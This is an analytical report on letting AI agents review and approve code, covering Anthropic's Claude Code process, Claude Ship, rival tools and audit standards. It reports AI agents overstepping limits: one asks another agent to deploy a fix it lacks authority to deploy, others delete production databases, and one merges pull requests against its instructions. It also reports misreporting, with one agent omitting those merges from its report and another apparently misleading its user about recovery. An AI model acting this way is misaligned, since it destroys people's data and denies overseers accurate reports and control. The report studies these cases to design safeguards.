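The team can't sort changes by file type alone. For example, system prompts, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives its model, are plain text like documentation, but changing one sentence can alter how the whole product behaves. A second classifier therefore checks whether a change needs another person's review even when its tier doesn't require it, and some parts of the codebase always need human review.

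The export button could easily end up in the low tier because it is an addition behind a flag. If both automated reviews missed the leak, no person would have to approve the change unless the second classifier or one of the special rules required it.

The change then goes through the merge queue, a staff trial and a staged release to customers. The staff might not notice the leak either, because someone testing with an administrator's account is allowed to see salaries.

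In the last stage, the author and an engineer on a weekly rota watch for reverts and incidents, and can switch off the flag or withdraw a broken version. After an incident, the team asks which stage should have caught the fault. For the leak, the answer might be the choice of tier, because a flag hides a feature from customers without making its code any safer.

These are one team's rules. Clinton writes that whole codebases elsewhere at Anthropic strictly require human approval, and that people review a sample of the automated approvals, weighted towards riskier changes.

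### Did the process make the code better?

Between June and September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code's repository more than doubled, and the share the team reverted fell by more than 40%. Anthropic published these figures about its own team, and nobody outside the company has checked them.

If merges exactly doubled and the reverted share fell by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would have risen by 20%, so these figures don't show that people had fewer faults to deal with.

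The comparison also can't show which stage, if any, caused the difference. The team was adjusting its reviewer throughout this period, and the models may have improved too. The mix of changes may also have shifted. Once documentation and wording can merge without human approval, engineers have a reason to submit more small changes that rarely need reverting. The invented figures below show how much a shift in the mix could matter.

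| | June | September |
|---|---|---|
| Routine changes merged | 500 | 1,600 |
| Routine changes reverted (1%) | 5 | 16 |
| Riskier changes merged | 500 | 500 |
| Riskier changes reverted (8%) | 40 | 40 |
| All changes merged | 1,000 | 2,100 |
| All changes reverted | 45 (4.5%) | 56 (2.7%) |

In this example, merges more than double and the reverted share falls by 41%, although neither kind of change has become safer. Anthropic could rule this out by publishing the revert rate for each tier. The later figure may also look better because changes merged in late September had only a few weeks to go wrong before the post appeared on 15 October.

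To measure one stage, the team would have to vary it while holding the others constant. It does something close to this for its bug reviewer. Engineers collected pull requests that had caused incidents or needed reverting, and people who knew the code confirmed where each bug was. The reviewer runs on this collection every day, and the team compares its scores whenever the model, tools or instructions change. This measure is much cleaner than the revert rate, though the collection contains only faults that somebody eventually noticed.

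Clinton reports a similar exercise for the company's chat service, claude.ai. The current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents, a useful gain given that the checks in place at the time missed all of them. But about two-thirds would still get through.

The share of Anthropic's pull requests that receive substantive comments from reviewers rose from 16% to 54%. Clinton connects this rise with a rule that agents must write a proof of each finding. The rule should make it harder for agents to report invented bugs, but it doesn't help them notice bugs they would otherwise miss.

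The team also has no circuit breaker yet, meaning an automatic rule that requires more human approvals when reverts or incidents rise. Somebody has to see the problem on a dashboard and tighten the rules by hand. The engineers want a circuit breaker before they let more changes merge without a person, though they were already merging low-tier changes that way.

### Fifty rounds in one night

One pull request for an internal tool went through more than 50 rounds of review and repair in a single night, as the reviewer kept finding more faults. The process ended when the developer responsible stopped it, Spargo reports in *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code*, an article produced with AI assistance.

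To find the cause, the team used a command that shows when each line of code last changed. About 59% of the code the reviewer kept commenting on had been there since the first review. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a reviewer that spent most of its effort on existing code, finding a few more old bugs each time. The other 41% was presumably added by the repairs, which gave the reviewer new code to criticise.

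Such loops are more likely when an agent wrote the code. A person might ignore a trivial comment, but an agent tends to act on every one, and each correction triggers another review. The team now sorts the reviewer's comments by how people responded, such as fixing the problem or replying that the behaviour was intentional. It also changed the rules for repeat reviews to make them end sooner.

| Internal pull requests | Before | After |
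|---|---|---|
| Passed in one round | 65% | 78% |
| Needed five or more rounds | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| Average number of reviews before passing | 2.08 | 1.32 |

The middle row shows the most important improvement. If every change had a 65% chance of passing in each round, only 0.35⁴, or about 1.5%, would have failed the first four rounds. The real figure was six times higher, so a minority of changes must have been getting stuck. After the fix, the same calculation gives 0.2% and the team measured 1.5%, so some changes still get stuck, but far fewer than before.

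A reviewer can also reduce the number of rounds by not reporting real bugs. To guard against this, the team tracks recall (the share of known bugs that the reviewer finds) alongside the number of rounds, and its written priorities put catching bugs first.

The case also gives some reason to doubt a clean review. The reviewer had read most of that code on the first pass and missed bugs that it found later. A change that passes in the first round isn't reviewed again, so it may contain bugs that the same reviewer could have found.

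### Should another company's model check the work?

The developer paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, calls Anthropic's process good but objects that every reviewer in it is Claude. In paddo's logs, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had passed and found a serious bug in 29 (57%).

Clinton takes the opposite view of Anthropic's reviewers, arguing that agents with narrow, separate jobs "do not share biases and blindspots". This claim seems too strong, since copies of one model may miss the same faults even with separate jobs.

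Still, paddo's figure probably exaggerates the benefit of a second model. It comes from one developer, who may have sought a second opinion mainly on doubtful changes. Some of the 29 bugs might also have turned up if Claude had read the code again, as happened during the 50 rounds. A company about to remove human approval could test this fairly and cheaply by sending each change that Claude had passed to both a different model and a fresh Claude reviewer, then comparing the real bugs they found.

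### Claude Ship

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic began offering parts of this process to customers as Claude Ship, which divides the work among three agents.

- Code Review looks for faults, at a depth that the customer chooses for each repository.
- PR Steward repairs faults, failed tests and merge conflicts. After each correction, it posts a comment explaining what it changed and how to undo it.
- Claude Approvals decides whether a change can go ahead without a person, according to the customer's approval policy.

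PR Steward repairs changes but can't approve or merge anything, so it never approves its own repairs. Claude Approvals and Code Review are less separate. A policy can have Claude Approvals rely on Code Review's findings. Under such a policy, if Code Review misses a fault, Claude Approvals may have no reason to stop the change.

Customers write the approval policy in ordinary language. The Tech Portal, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that a pull request can be merged without a person touching it. For this to happen, the policy must let Claude approve that kind of change, the repository's other rules must not also require a person's approval, and somebody must have enabled GitHub's auto-merge or a merge queue. Enabling that setting may have been the last decision a person made, months before the merge.

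Anthropic warns that Claude Ship "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues", ITPro reports. The company recommends that most customers start in observe-only mode, a form of shadow mode, before requiring approval from Claude Approvals to merge changes. Even in this mode, a policy that relies on Code Review triggers a paid review, according to Help Net Security.

Anthropic advertises Claude Ship with the Claude Code team's results, but it acknowledges that on that team Claude's review is "one layer of a broader process". The process also includes a trial among Anthropic's staff, a staged release and an engineer watching for incidents. Customers who switch on the three agents have to supply their own versions of these safeguards, and without them they have little reason to expect the same fall in reverts.

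### A policy for the accounting company

The accounting company's policy file might contain the following rules.

1. Claude may approve a change that affects only documentation or on-screen wording, if all checks pass and Code Review has no open findings.
2. One person other than the author must approve any other change.
3. Two people must approve a change that affects payments, who can see salaries, or this policy.
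4. Judge a feature behind a flag as if the flag were on.
5. If two rules apply, follow the stricter one.

Suppose agents then submit three changes.

| Change | Rule | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a misspelt heading on a help page | 1 | None |
| Load the slow page faster by using quicker code to sort its table | 2 | One |
| Add the export button behind a switched-off flag | 3 and 4 | Two |

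The third change shows how much the wording matters. Under the Claude Code team's tiers, an addition behind a flag is low risk and can merge without human approval. Rule 4 removes that exemption, and the change then needs two people under rule 3.

Rule 3 works only if Claude detects that the exported table includes salaries, which the diff may not show. If Claude misses this, the change falls under rule 2 and one person still has to look at it. Making human approval the default therefore limits the damage from a wrong classification, but people must also approve many harmless changes, such as a new button colour, until somebody adds them to rule 1.

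Rule 3 also protects the policy file. It is plain text and could be mistaken for documentation, so without this protection an agent could propose wider powers for itself and then approve the proposal under rule 1.

### Where other companies draw the line

Clinton reports that Intercom, the messaging-software company, automatically approves 19% of its pull requests. Its deployments doubled while the downtime caused by faulty code changes fell by 35%, or about two-thirds per deployment. Downtime is a better measure of harm than reverts because it reflects what customers experienced. But a few long outages can dominate the total, and this is another before-and-after comparison, reported by a company that sells the kind of tool involved. Much of the improvement may also come from the roughly four-fifths of pull requests that were not automatically approved.

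GitHub has moved towards automatic approval more cautiously. According to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, approvals from Copilot, its AI agent, once appeared beside human ones but didn't count towards the required reviews. Since September 2026 they can count if an administrator allows it. Administrators can also choose which file paths Copilot may approve. GitHub cancels Copilot's approval if anyone adds code afterwards, so an agent can't get a harmless change approved and then add a dangerous one under the same approval. GitHub's agentic workflows, which run coding agents automatically on tasks in a repository, let those agents open pull requests but not merge them.

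Rules based on file paths are predictable, and a misleading description of a change doesn't affect them. However, they work only if risky code is in the expected place. If the accounting company lets Copilot approve anything in its page design folder, and the export button's code is in that folder, the leak could get through. A classifier that reads the change might catch the leak, but it might also misjudge the change. The Claude Code team uses both methods, which makes sense because they fail for different reasons.

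Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, lets each part of a codebase have its own approval policy. According to Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval*, the agent follows the most specific policy when two conflict. If it can't tell which is more specific, it follows the stricter one and avoids approving the change automatically. The first rule could weaken a company's safeguards. If the company-wide policy requires two people for anything involving salaries, but the policy for the export folder lets the agent approve routine changes, the agent might follow the folder's policy. The accounting company's fifth rule would prevent this, although a team with a good reason for an exception would then have to get the company-wide policy changed.

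The table sets out who may approve what, including Vercel's main repository for comparison.

| Arrangement | What an agent may approve | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code team | Low-risk changes that pass the automated reviews | Medium-risk changes (one person) and high-risk changes (two) |
| Claude Ship | Whatever the customer's policy allows | Whatever the policy or the repository's other rules reserve for people |
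| Copilot code review | Nothing by default; files in permitted paths if an administrator allows it | Everything else |
| Cursor | Whatever the most specific policy allows | Whatever the policies reserve for people, and conflicts that the agent can't resolve |
| Intercom | 19% of pull requests | Presumably the rest |
| Vercel's monorepo | Low-risk changes | High-risk changes and files with code owners |

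Companies also differ over whose approval counts. GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests, and someone who assigns a task to Copilot can't approve the resulting pull request. Claude Ship lets the customer decide whether the author counts towards the required number of human approvals, according to Spargo. If the author counts, the author alone may satisfy a rule that requires one person's approval.

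## What escapes oversight when no person follows the changes?

An approval policy applies to one pull request at a time, so it can miss failures that appear only when several changes, each fine on its own, are combined in the product. It can also miss failures caused by actions that never go through a pull request. Someone who follows the work from week to week may notice these failures, although people miss many of them too.

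### Three harmless changes

Suppose the accounting software company has fixed its export button so that only authorised staff can export salaries. In the same week, agents merge three more changes, all involving a temporary file store that so far holds only previews of customers' logos.

| Day | Change | Why it looks safe |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The export button, behind a switched-off flag, saves each spreadsheet in the store and gives the customer a link | The link is a long random string, and the store deletes files after a minute |
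| Wednesday | The store keeps files for 30 days, because previews were vanishing too soon | The store holds only logos, which are public |
| Thursday | Links become short and numbered, so support staff can find a preview | The store still holds only logos |

On Friday somebody turns on the feature flag. A customer exports a table, gets a link ending in 1042, changes the number to 1041 out of curiosity, and opens another company's payroll.

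The export feature relied on random links and quick deletion for security. Agents removed both while the store held nothing worth protecting, so reviewers had no obvious reason to object. Stricter approval might not have helped either. The company's policy would have required two people to approve Monday's change, but the change would have been safe when they read it, and the leak began on Friday, a day with no merges.

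A merge queue would catch the payroll leak only if a test checked for it. Clinton describes tests at Anthropic for invariants, rules that must always hold, such as one user never being able to read another's data. A test like that could catch the leak if it exported a table from one account, tried the neighbouring links from another, and ran with the flag on. A product with 20 flags has over a million combinations of settings, so the company can't test them all, but it could at least rerun the test before anybody changes a flag.

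Agents that work separately are especially likely to produce such combinations. Smol AI's *High-Throughput Agents Need a Routed Monorepo* points out that separate workspaces stop agents from overwriting each other's files, but don't show when two agents have both changed the sign-in rules. At 30,000 changes a day, there are about 450 million pairs. Nearly all are unrelated, and the difficulty is identifying the rest.

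### Thirty failures a day

If 0.1% of changes caused a failure, a company merging 30,000 changes a day would have 30 failures a day, or about 11,000 a year. The rate is hypothetical, and many of the failures might be trivial. At the 2,500 changes a day that Anthropic was merging in May, the same rate would have meant two or three failures a day. To have that few at 30,000 changes a day, a company would have to make each change twelve times less likely to cause a failure.

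The number of faults in the product at any time also depends on how long they take to find:

Undiscovered faults = new faults per day × average days to find each one

If 30 new faults appeared each day and each took a week to find, the product would contain about 210 undiscovered faults. They would also be harder to trace. At this pace about 1,250 changes merge in an average hour, so even an engineer who knew the hour a problem began would have about 1,250 possible causes to consider. Returning the product to its state an hour earlier would also remove all the good changes merged in that hour.

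Checking a sample afterwards is of limited help. If people read a random 1% of the changes, they would read 300 a day and come across a failing one about every three days, which they might not recognise. Anthropic weights its sample towards riskier changes, which should improve the odds of finding a failing one if the risk labels are right, but the export example shows how they can be wrong.

Honeycomb, which sells tools for monitoring software, has published one of the few accounts of how failure counts change as agents write more code. Merges on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74, and by June 2026 AI was writing at least 82.6% of new code. *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that incidents rose roughly in line with the number of changes. The company now aims to make each failure easy to contain instead of holding the count flat. This is reasonable for a broken page layout, which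 engineers can undo in minutes, but it doesn't work for leaked salaries, because engineers can't undo the leak.

### Faults that pass every reviewer

In spring 2026, Claude Code users complained for weeks that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes, one of which had a bug that passed every check.

Claude Code normally keeps Claude's reasoning in the conversation history so that Claude can see why it made earlier edits. On 26 March the team released a change meant to make old sessions cheaper to resume. The program was supposed to clear old reasoning once if a session had been idle for over an hour, but a bug made it keep clearing the reasoning at every later turn. Claude kept working but increasingly had no record of the reasons for its actions, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose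 odd tools.

The change had passed several human and automated reviews, tests of individual parts and of the whole program, automated verification, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company. One changed how the program displayed Claude's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The team took over a week to find the cause and released the fix on 10 April, 15 days after the faulty change.

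The bug arose where three systems met, so a reviewer looking at only one of them could easily miss it. Anthropic later gave the faulty pull requests to its review agent again. With access to all the relevant repositories, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 didn't. Anthropic responded by letting its reviewers see more repositories. The result is encouraging, but it covers a single bug that people already knew about, and Anthropic didn't report how many false alarms the newer model would raise on sound changes.

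Another of the three changes is a real example of a combined effect. On 16 April the team told Claude to write at most 25 words between actions and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but the limits, together with other changes to the instructions, made Claude worse at coding. One test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop, and the team removed the limits on 20 April.

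The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic started investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, pointed out to LeadDev that the explanation came about seven weeks after the first change.

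People had reviewed the faulty code, so the case gives little reason to think that human approval alone would catch such faults. The company credits users, some of whom posted examples it could reproduce. Customers are a useful last check on faults that annoy them, but they are much less useful when someone else suffers the harm, as when a stranger downloads their payroll.

### When one agent asks another

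After an alarm in one of Anthropic's running products, a Claude agent reads the logs, looks for the cause and writes a report. Sometimes it also writes a fix, but it can't deploy one. Clinton lists its three permissions: writing new documents, posting in company channels and reading production logs.

After a model upgrade, this agent took the initiative to ask another Claude agent, which could write code, to push the fix in a Slack message. A human review gate caught the request, as Anthropic had intended.

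Clinton doesn't mention any change to the agent's permissions. The upgraded model used its right to post messages in a way the security team had not fully considered. In practice, an agent's authority includes whatever other agents will do at its request. If one agent can message a second, which can message a third that can release software, the first may be able to get software released.

Anthropic concluded that a company should limit an agent's access and actions rather than rely on its instructions or on beliefs about what the model can do. An agent told "don't deploy fixes" may misread or ignore the instruction, but it can't deploy them directly if it has no deployment credentials. The company must apply the same limit to requests between agents, for example by letting the agent that receives a request use only permissions that both agents have. Access limits don't depend on an agent's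 motives, which matters because developers have also reported agents deliberately evading oversight.

Agents at Anthropic now routinely talk to each other on Slack, and Clinton recommends that they use the same channels as people. The company logs every message, treats agents as a possible insider threat, and has alerts for suspicious behaviour. An investigator can use the logs to reconstruct who asked for a change, but the logs can't stop the change from merging.

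Human approval was therefore important. If a classifier had put the fix in a tier that doesn't need human approval, another agent could have approved it, and possibly nobody would have learned about the request. A company that removes human approval from low-risk changes should at least check which agent requested each change and whether that agent was allowed to request it.

### Nine seconds outside the merge gate

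A coding agent can do great damage without proposing any change to the code. On 24 April 2026, one deleted the production database (the live customer data) of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Leib (2026) relays founder Jeremy Crane's account in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the product for testing. When its credentials didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. The deletion took about nine seconds and also removed the backups on that volume.

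The agent had found the token it needed, a kind of password for programs, in a file unrelated to its task. Crane explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that he had created the token to add and remove web addresses and didn't know it could also delete data. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". Anthropic drew a similar lesson from its Slack incident.

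Railway, which hosted the data, accepts much of this account. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), the company acknowledges that its process for creating tokens made it easy to grant too much access. Crane complained that customers couldn't restrict tokens at all, but Railway maintains that narrower tokens existed, though they were not the obvious choice.

The two companies agree that a single command deleted the data immediately. People who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used an older API, which had no such delay until Railway added one after the incident.

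The next morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. By Sunday, Railway had recovered the data from separate disaster backups. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. Crane had waited more than 30 hours for a definite answer.

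In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a user's live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the user, Jason Lemkin, had declared a freeze on all changes, and that the agent afterward appeared to mislead him about whether he could recover the data.

A 48-hour delay is a good safeguard if somebody notices the deletion in that time. PocketOS's customers noticed overnight. If an agent deleted records that the accounting company needs only for its year-end report, the delay might expire months before anyone looked for them.

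*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reviews 142 studies of security in AI-assisted development. It finds that risks grow as agents are given more authority to act, while most defences rely on a model's judgement. PocketOS had rules for the model but no effective limit on what the token could do. A company that wants to know what its agents can damage should therefore start with the credentials they could find, including any left in old files.

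### Who still understands the code?

Many experienced developers worry that they will stop understanding their own software. Shukla, Feng and Wang (*Hedwig*, 2026) surveyed 21 software engineers before designing a new coding agent. All but one had programmed for at least eight years, and all but one used coding agents at least weekly.

| Concern | Engineers, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Subtle bugs that pass review | 13 |
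| Losing their understanding of the codebase | 12 |
| Security holes | 10 |
| Agents working from outdated or wrong information | 9 |

Most of the engineers didn't want to supervise every step. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at important milestones, and two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened. The survey is small and measures what people fear, so it can't show how much understanding they have lost.

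Nobody on the Claude Code team has a complete mental picture of the program, and @IT reports that the team sees no need for one. An engineer who wants to understand part of the code asks Claude to explain it, which takes a few minutes. The explanation describes the current code, whereas written documentation often goes out of date.

The team used to emphasise understanding more. In an undated O'Reilly article, Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, said engineers were still expected "for now" to understand every line an agent created. She considered this the only way to prevent unknown security holes and respond quickly to incidents. The two positions are compatible, since an engineer can understand her own changes without knowing the whole program. But once agents merge changes that no person has read, the program may contain parts that nobody has ever understood.

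For routine work, the team's present view seems right. No one person understands all of a large program even when people write every line, and an accurate explanation from the agent on request is better than a colleague's memory from two years ago. Relying on the agent works as long as the engineer knows what to ask, has time to check the answer, and can reach the agent.

It works less well for design decisions. The engineers who built Anthropic's new code storage system all rated Claude better than themselves at writing code, but they kept control of the overall design. @IT reports that they often had to stop Claude when it broke a core constraint or made something too elaborate. They could do this because they already knew the constraints. Someone who had to ask Claude what the constraints were might get an explanation with the same mistake, since models can share blind spots.

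An agent's explanation of its actions can also sound more reliable than it is. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent why it had deleted the database, the agent fluently listed the rules it had broken. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes this as confessing without understanding. The agent wrote the list afterward, in answer to an angry customer, so it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion.

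The fear is most justified when the agent is unavailable. Suppose payroll stops at the accounting company on the last morning of the month, during a cloud failure that has also taken its coding agent offline. If a recent change caused the fault, an engineer can switch off a flag or return to an earlier version without understanding the code. But if the cause is damaged data, they have to trace the problem through code that no one has read, while thousands of employees wait to be paid.

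Saved explanations of the code would help, but agents may have changed it since writing them. A second agent from another provider would reduce the risk, unless both depend on the same cloud. The company could also have engineers practice repairing a planted fault without agents a few times a year. If they couldn't repair it quickly enough, the company would know which parts of the program someone needs to understand before a real outage.

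### Correct features for the wrong purpose

The remaining change behind the Claude Code complaints contained no bug. On 4 March the team lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude did, because long pauses had made the program seem frozen. In the company's tests, the lower setting made Claude slightly worse but much faster on most tasks. Users began to complain that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. The team made the setting easier to see, but most users left it unchanged. On 7 April the team restored the old default, after users said they preferred better answers and would choose speed themselves for simple tasks.

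A code reviewer would have had no reason to stop this change, because the code did what the team wanted. The people on the team had misjudged what users wanted, so keeping humans in charge of feature selection doesn't prevent such mistakes. But the team could tell from the complaints that it had made the wrong choice.

If the accounting company also let its agents choose features, that recognition might never come. Suppose the company exists to help small businesses finish their accounts quickly, and its agents choose features that customers use often. They add a daily summary, then reminders to read it, then a feed of comparisons with similar businesses. Every feature works, and usage rises. After a year, customers spend twice as long in the product but finish their accounts no sooner.

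If the agents misjudge what customers want, no test would fail, because the agents wrote the specifications from the same misjudgment. A metric that rewards the wrong thing can mislead people too, but a product manager who talks to customers may hear complaints, for example that they are tired of reminders. Human code reviewers also sometimes ask why a change is needed, so removing them takes away another chance to question it.

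Keeping people in charge of the rules wouldn't necessarily solve this. At the highest level of autonomy that Jha and colleagues describe, agents start maintenance and improvement work themselves, while people approve only the policies and any exceptions. The reminders wouldn't break any policy, so they would never reach a person as an exception. To notice the problem, somebody would have to use the product regularly, ask customers what they were trying to do, and compare the answers with what the agents had built.

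## Who is accountable, and do the rules require a human approver?

Suppose the export button reaches customers without its permission check, and a junior clerk downloads everyone's salary. The accounting software company then has to establish who authorised the change, whether it can prove that, and who pays for the harm. An agent may have approved the change under a rule that a manager wrote, while the record names an engineer who never saw it. The company may owe compensation whoever approved the change.

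Most standards that software companies follow don't require a person to approve every change, but they do require evidence of how the company controls its changes. Agents can make that evidence misleading.

### Approvals in a person's name

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines all 786 pull requests that Bashi AI, a London start-up that makes credit-analysis software, merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. In two weeks, 71 changes entered the main codebase based on approvals that an agent had submitted through the account of Adam Manji, the company's technical lead and the paper's author. GitHub recorded each one as an ordinary approval by Manji.

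The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside accountant examines how a business protects its customers' data. The company required each change to pass a test and get approval from someone other than its author. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at once, and none had a GitHub account of its own. One session reviewed his colleagues' pull requests and approved them through his account.

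For each merge, Manji checked whether a non-author had approved the exact version before it was merged, and whether that version had passed the test by then. He then matched GitHub's records with saved transcripts of his agents' sessions to find out which approvals and merges the agents had issued. He checked 30 of these matches by hand, and 29 were right.

Before October the rule had gaps, some of which agents created by suspending it. From 3 October, all 263 merges into the main branch, excluding routine updates by a dependency bot, met both conditions.

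| Whose approval the merge relied on | Merges |
|---|---|
| An engineer's account, for a change opened through Manji's account | 185 |
| An engineer's account, for a change opened through the other engineer's account | 7 |
| Manji's account only, submitted by an agent | 71 |

In 57 of the 71 cases, the change also carried a marker showing that an agent had worked on it. In those merges, an agent helped write the change and an agent submitted the approval, but GitHub shows one person checking another's work. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 had reached the running product.

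Manji made some of the decisions behind these figures himself and had an agent pass them on, so the figures don't prove that nobody decided. He left other decisions to the agents and kept no record of which were which, so he can't now tell how many of the approvals in his name were his own decisions.

The 192 approvals from engineers' accounts are uncertain too, because Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers. One engineer told him that review agents read the diff, ran the tests and drafted the review, and then the engineer checked the findings and decided whether to approve. When asked to rate from 1 to 5 whether they had read and understood every changed line, the two engineers answered 3 and 4.

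Changes can also merge without meeting the conditions of their approval. Shortly after the study period, an engineer approved two changes provided that somebody first fixed a figure that would otherwise have passed as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes merged without the fix.

Agents sometimes acted without authority. In August, one agent that had been told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. Its report didn't mention the merges, and the team found them through a routine query. An account name would have been poor evidence that the merges were authorised, since the agent's instructions ruled them out.

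This evidence comes from one team of three people. Manji directed the agents, manages the engineers he surveyed, and wrote the paper with AI assistance. No auditor has assessed his evidence. Agents could submit a very different share of approvals on other teams. But any company whose agents use people's accounts will have trouble showing which decisions people made.

### Separate identities and logged reasons

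The simplest improvement is to give each agent its own account. GitHub would then show that an agent had approved a change, and an auditor could count such approvals. Those approvals could still satisfy the merge gate. Manji therefore suggests requiring approval from code owners, who would all be people, and letting only people change the protection settings. His company had not yet tried this when he wrote.

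That arrangement suits a company that wants a person to approve everything. If the accounting company lets an agent approve corrections to its help pages, it also needs to record which rule gave the agent that power. The entries below are invented.

| Question | Agents share people's accounts | Agents have their own accounts and log their reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the change? | Engineer A | A coding agent that engineer A started |
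| Who approved it? | Engineer B | The approval agent |
| On whose authority? | Not recorded | Rule 1 of the approval policy, which the head of engineering signed in March |
| Why? | Not recorded | Only help text changed, all checks passed, no open findings |

An auditor could check the last entry against the diff and the test results, so it is useful even if the agent's explanation doesn't reveal what led it to approve. The entry about authority needs more protection, because an agent could write "the head of engineering agreed" when she didn't. Manji would have the person submit the decision through a channel that no agent can use, such as an account whose password no agent has.

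A company should also define what a human approval means. At Bashi AI, one engineer's approval meant the engineer had checked the agents' findings and accepted the change. A customer who heard that "a second engineer approves every change" would probably imagine a more thorough review.

### What the standards require

For SOC 2, criterion CC8.1 of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023) calls for a company to authorise, test, approve and implement changes in a controlled way. Manji notes that it doesn't prescribe review by two people, though his company chose approval by someone other than the author as its evidence. A company that has told its auditors that people approve every change could therefore break its own control by letting an agent approve one, even though the criterion might have allowed another arrangement.

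Auditors may still expect a second party. The institute revised its "points of focus" in 2022, and *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, by the audit firm Wolf & Company, stresses that nobody should be able to approve or test their own work. Points of focus are considerations, not criteria, according to the accounting firm AAFCPAs (2023), and Colby's *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* (2023) confirms that the revision left the criteria unchanged. It is less clear whether two agents count as two parties. A user on a forum run by the compliance software company Vanta asks, in a post titled *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, whether others treat an AI's pass or fail as the authorised approval.

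Authorising and approving are separate steps in CC8.1. In most teams, one person authorises the work by accepting a task, and another approves the finished change. If agents choose the features as well as merge them, agents can make both decisions, and the company needs evidence for each.

The rules for payment cards are more specific, and they are stricter for human review than for automated review. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) requires companies to review their own software for vulnerabilities before releasing it. The review can be manual, automated or both. If people do the review, the reviewer can't be the author, and a manager who is neither author nor reviewer must also approve the change, so a change written by a person involves three people. The same clause requires no human reviewer if the review is purely automated.

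Other parts of the card standard still apply. Companies have to authorise and track every change, and separate roles so that only reviewed and approved changes reach the running product. According to the standard, separating duties makes fraud harder because two people would have to collude. Two agents don't provide the same protection if one engineer can rewrite both agents' instructions. Small teams may use other procedures that achieve the same accountability.

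SLSA, a voluntary framework for showing where software came from and how its makers controlled it, is the only one of these standards that explicitly requires people. Of the four levels in SLSA's *Source*, the second requires tamper-resistant records of who made each change and when, and the third requires continuous enforcement of the organisation's own rules. The fourth requires two "trusted persons", defined as humans, to agree to every change to a protected branch. One of them can be the person who submits the change. If an agent submits a change under its own name, two people therefore have to review it, but if the agent uses an engineer's account, the same change would appear to need only one reviewer besides the engineer. This gives a company aiming for the fourth level an incentive to conceal its agents' work by submitting it through people's accounts.

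SLSA makes an exception for "trusted robots" such as Dependabot, which an organisation may allow to merge changes that two people haven't reviewed. A trusted robot may act only in explicitly defined contexts, and it must be impossible for one person acting alone to influence its identity or code. An agent that merges only documentation fixes might qualify if changing its instructions took two people. It would be harder to make that case for an agent that decides what to build. An attacker who steers an agent with a hidden comment hasn't changed its code, so the agent might satisfy the wording of the definition but not its purpose.

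Under *PW.7*, the part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) secure development framework that covers checking code, an organisation decides whether to have a person read the code, use tools to analyse it, or do both. The tools may work without a person. NIST lists version 1.1 of the framework, from February 2022, as final. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) is a draft revision from December 2025.

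Financial reporting depends more on separating duties. In the United States, section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires managers of listed companies to report each year on whether their controls over financial reporting work, but it doesn't mention code review. Most of these companies use a control framework from COSO, a group of accounting bodies, under which managers should separate incompatible duties or find another control where that is impractical. If a company changes the program that calculates its own revenue, its auditors will normally want to see that the author couldn't deploy the change alone. An approving agent might help satisfy them, but not if the author also controls that agent.

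| Standard | Controlled process | Second party | Human approver for each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Required | Commonly expected | Not required |
| Payment cards | Required | Required for manual review; roles must be separate | Required for manual review |
| SLSA, level 4 | Required | Required | Two people, apart from exceptions for trusted robots |
| NIST framework | Required | Organisation decides | Organisation decides |
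| US financial reporting | Required | Expected, or another control in its place | Not specified |

### Mirage Security and Vercel

Mirage Security and its auditors have agreed on a policy that lets AI approve low-risk code. A person must approve all other code, and people do a further review each week.

Vercel also lets an agent approve low-risk changes. Phamous and two colleagues justify this by arguing that compliance frameworks require a well-defined process for managing changes, but not manual peer review. One of them, Kacee Taylor, is the company's head of governance, risk and compliance. The three also say that the classifier improved the company's records, because every pull request now has a written risk assessment.

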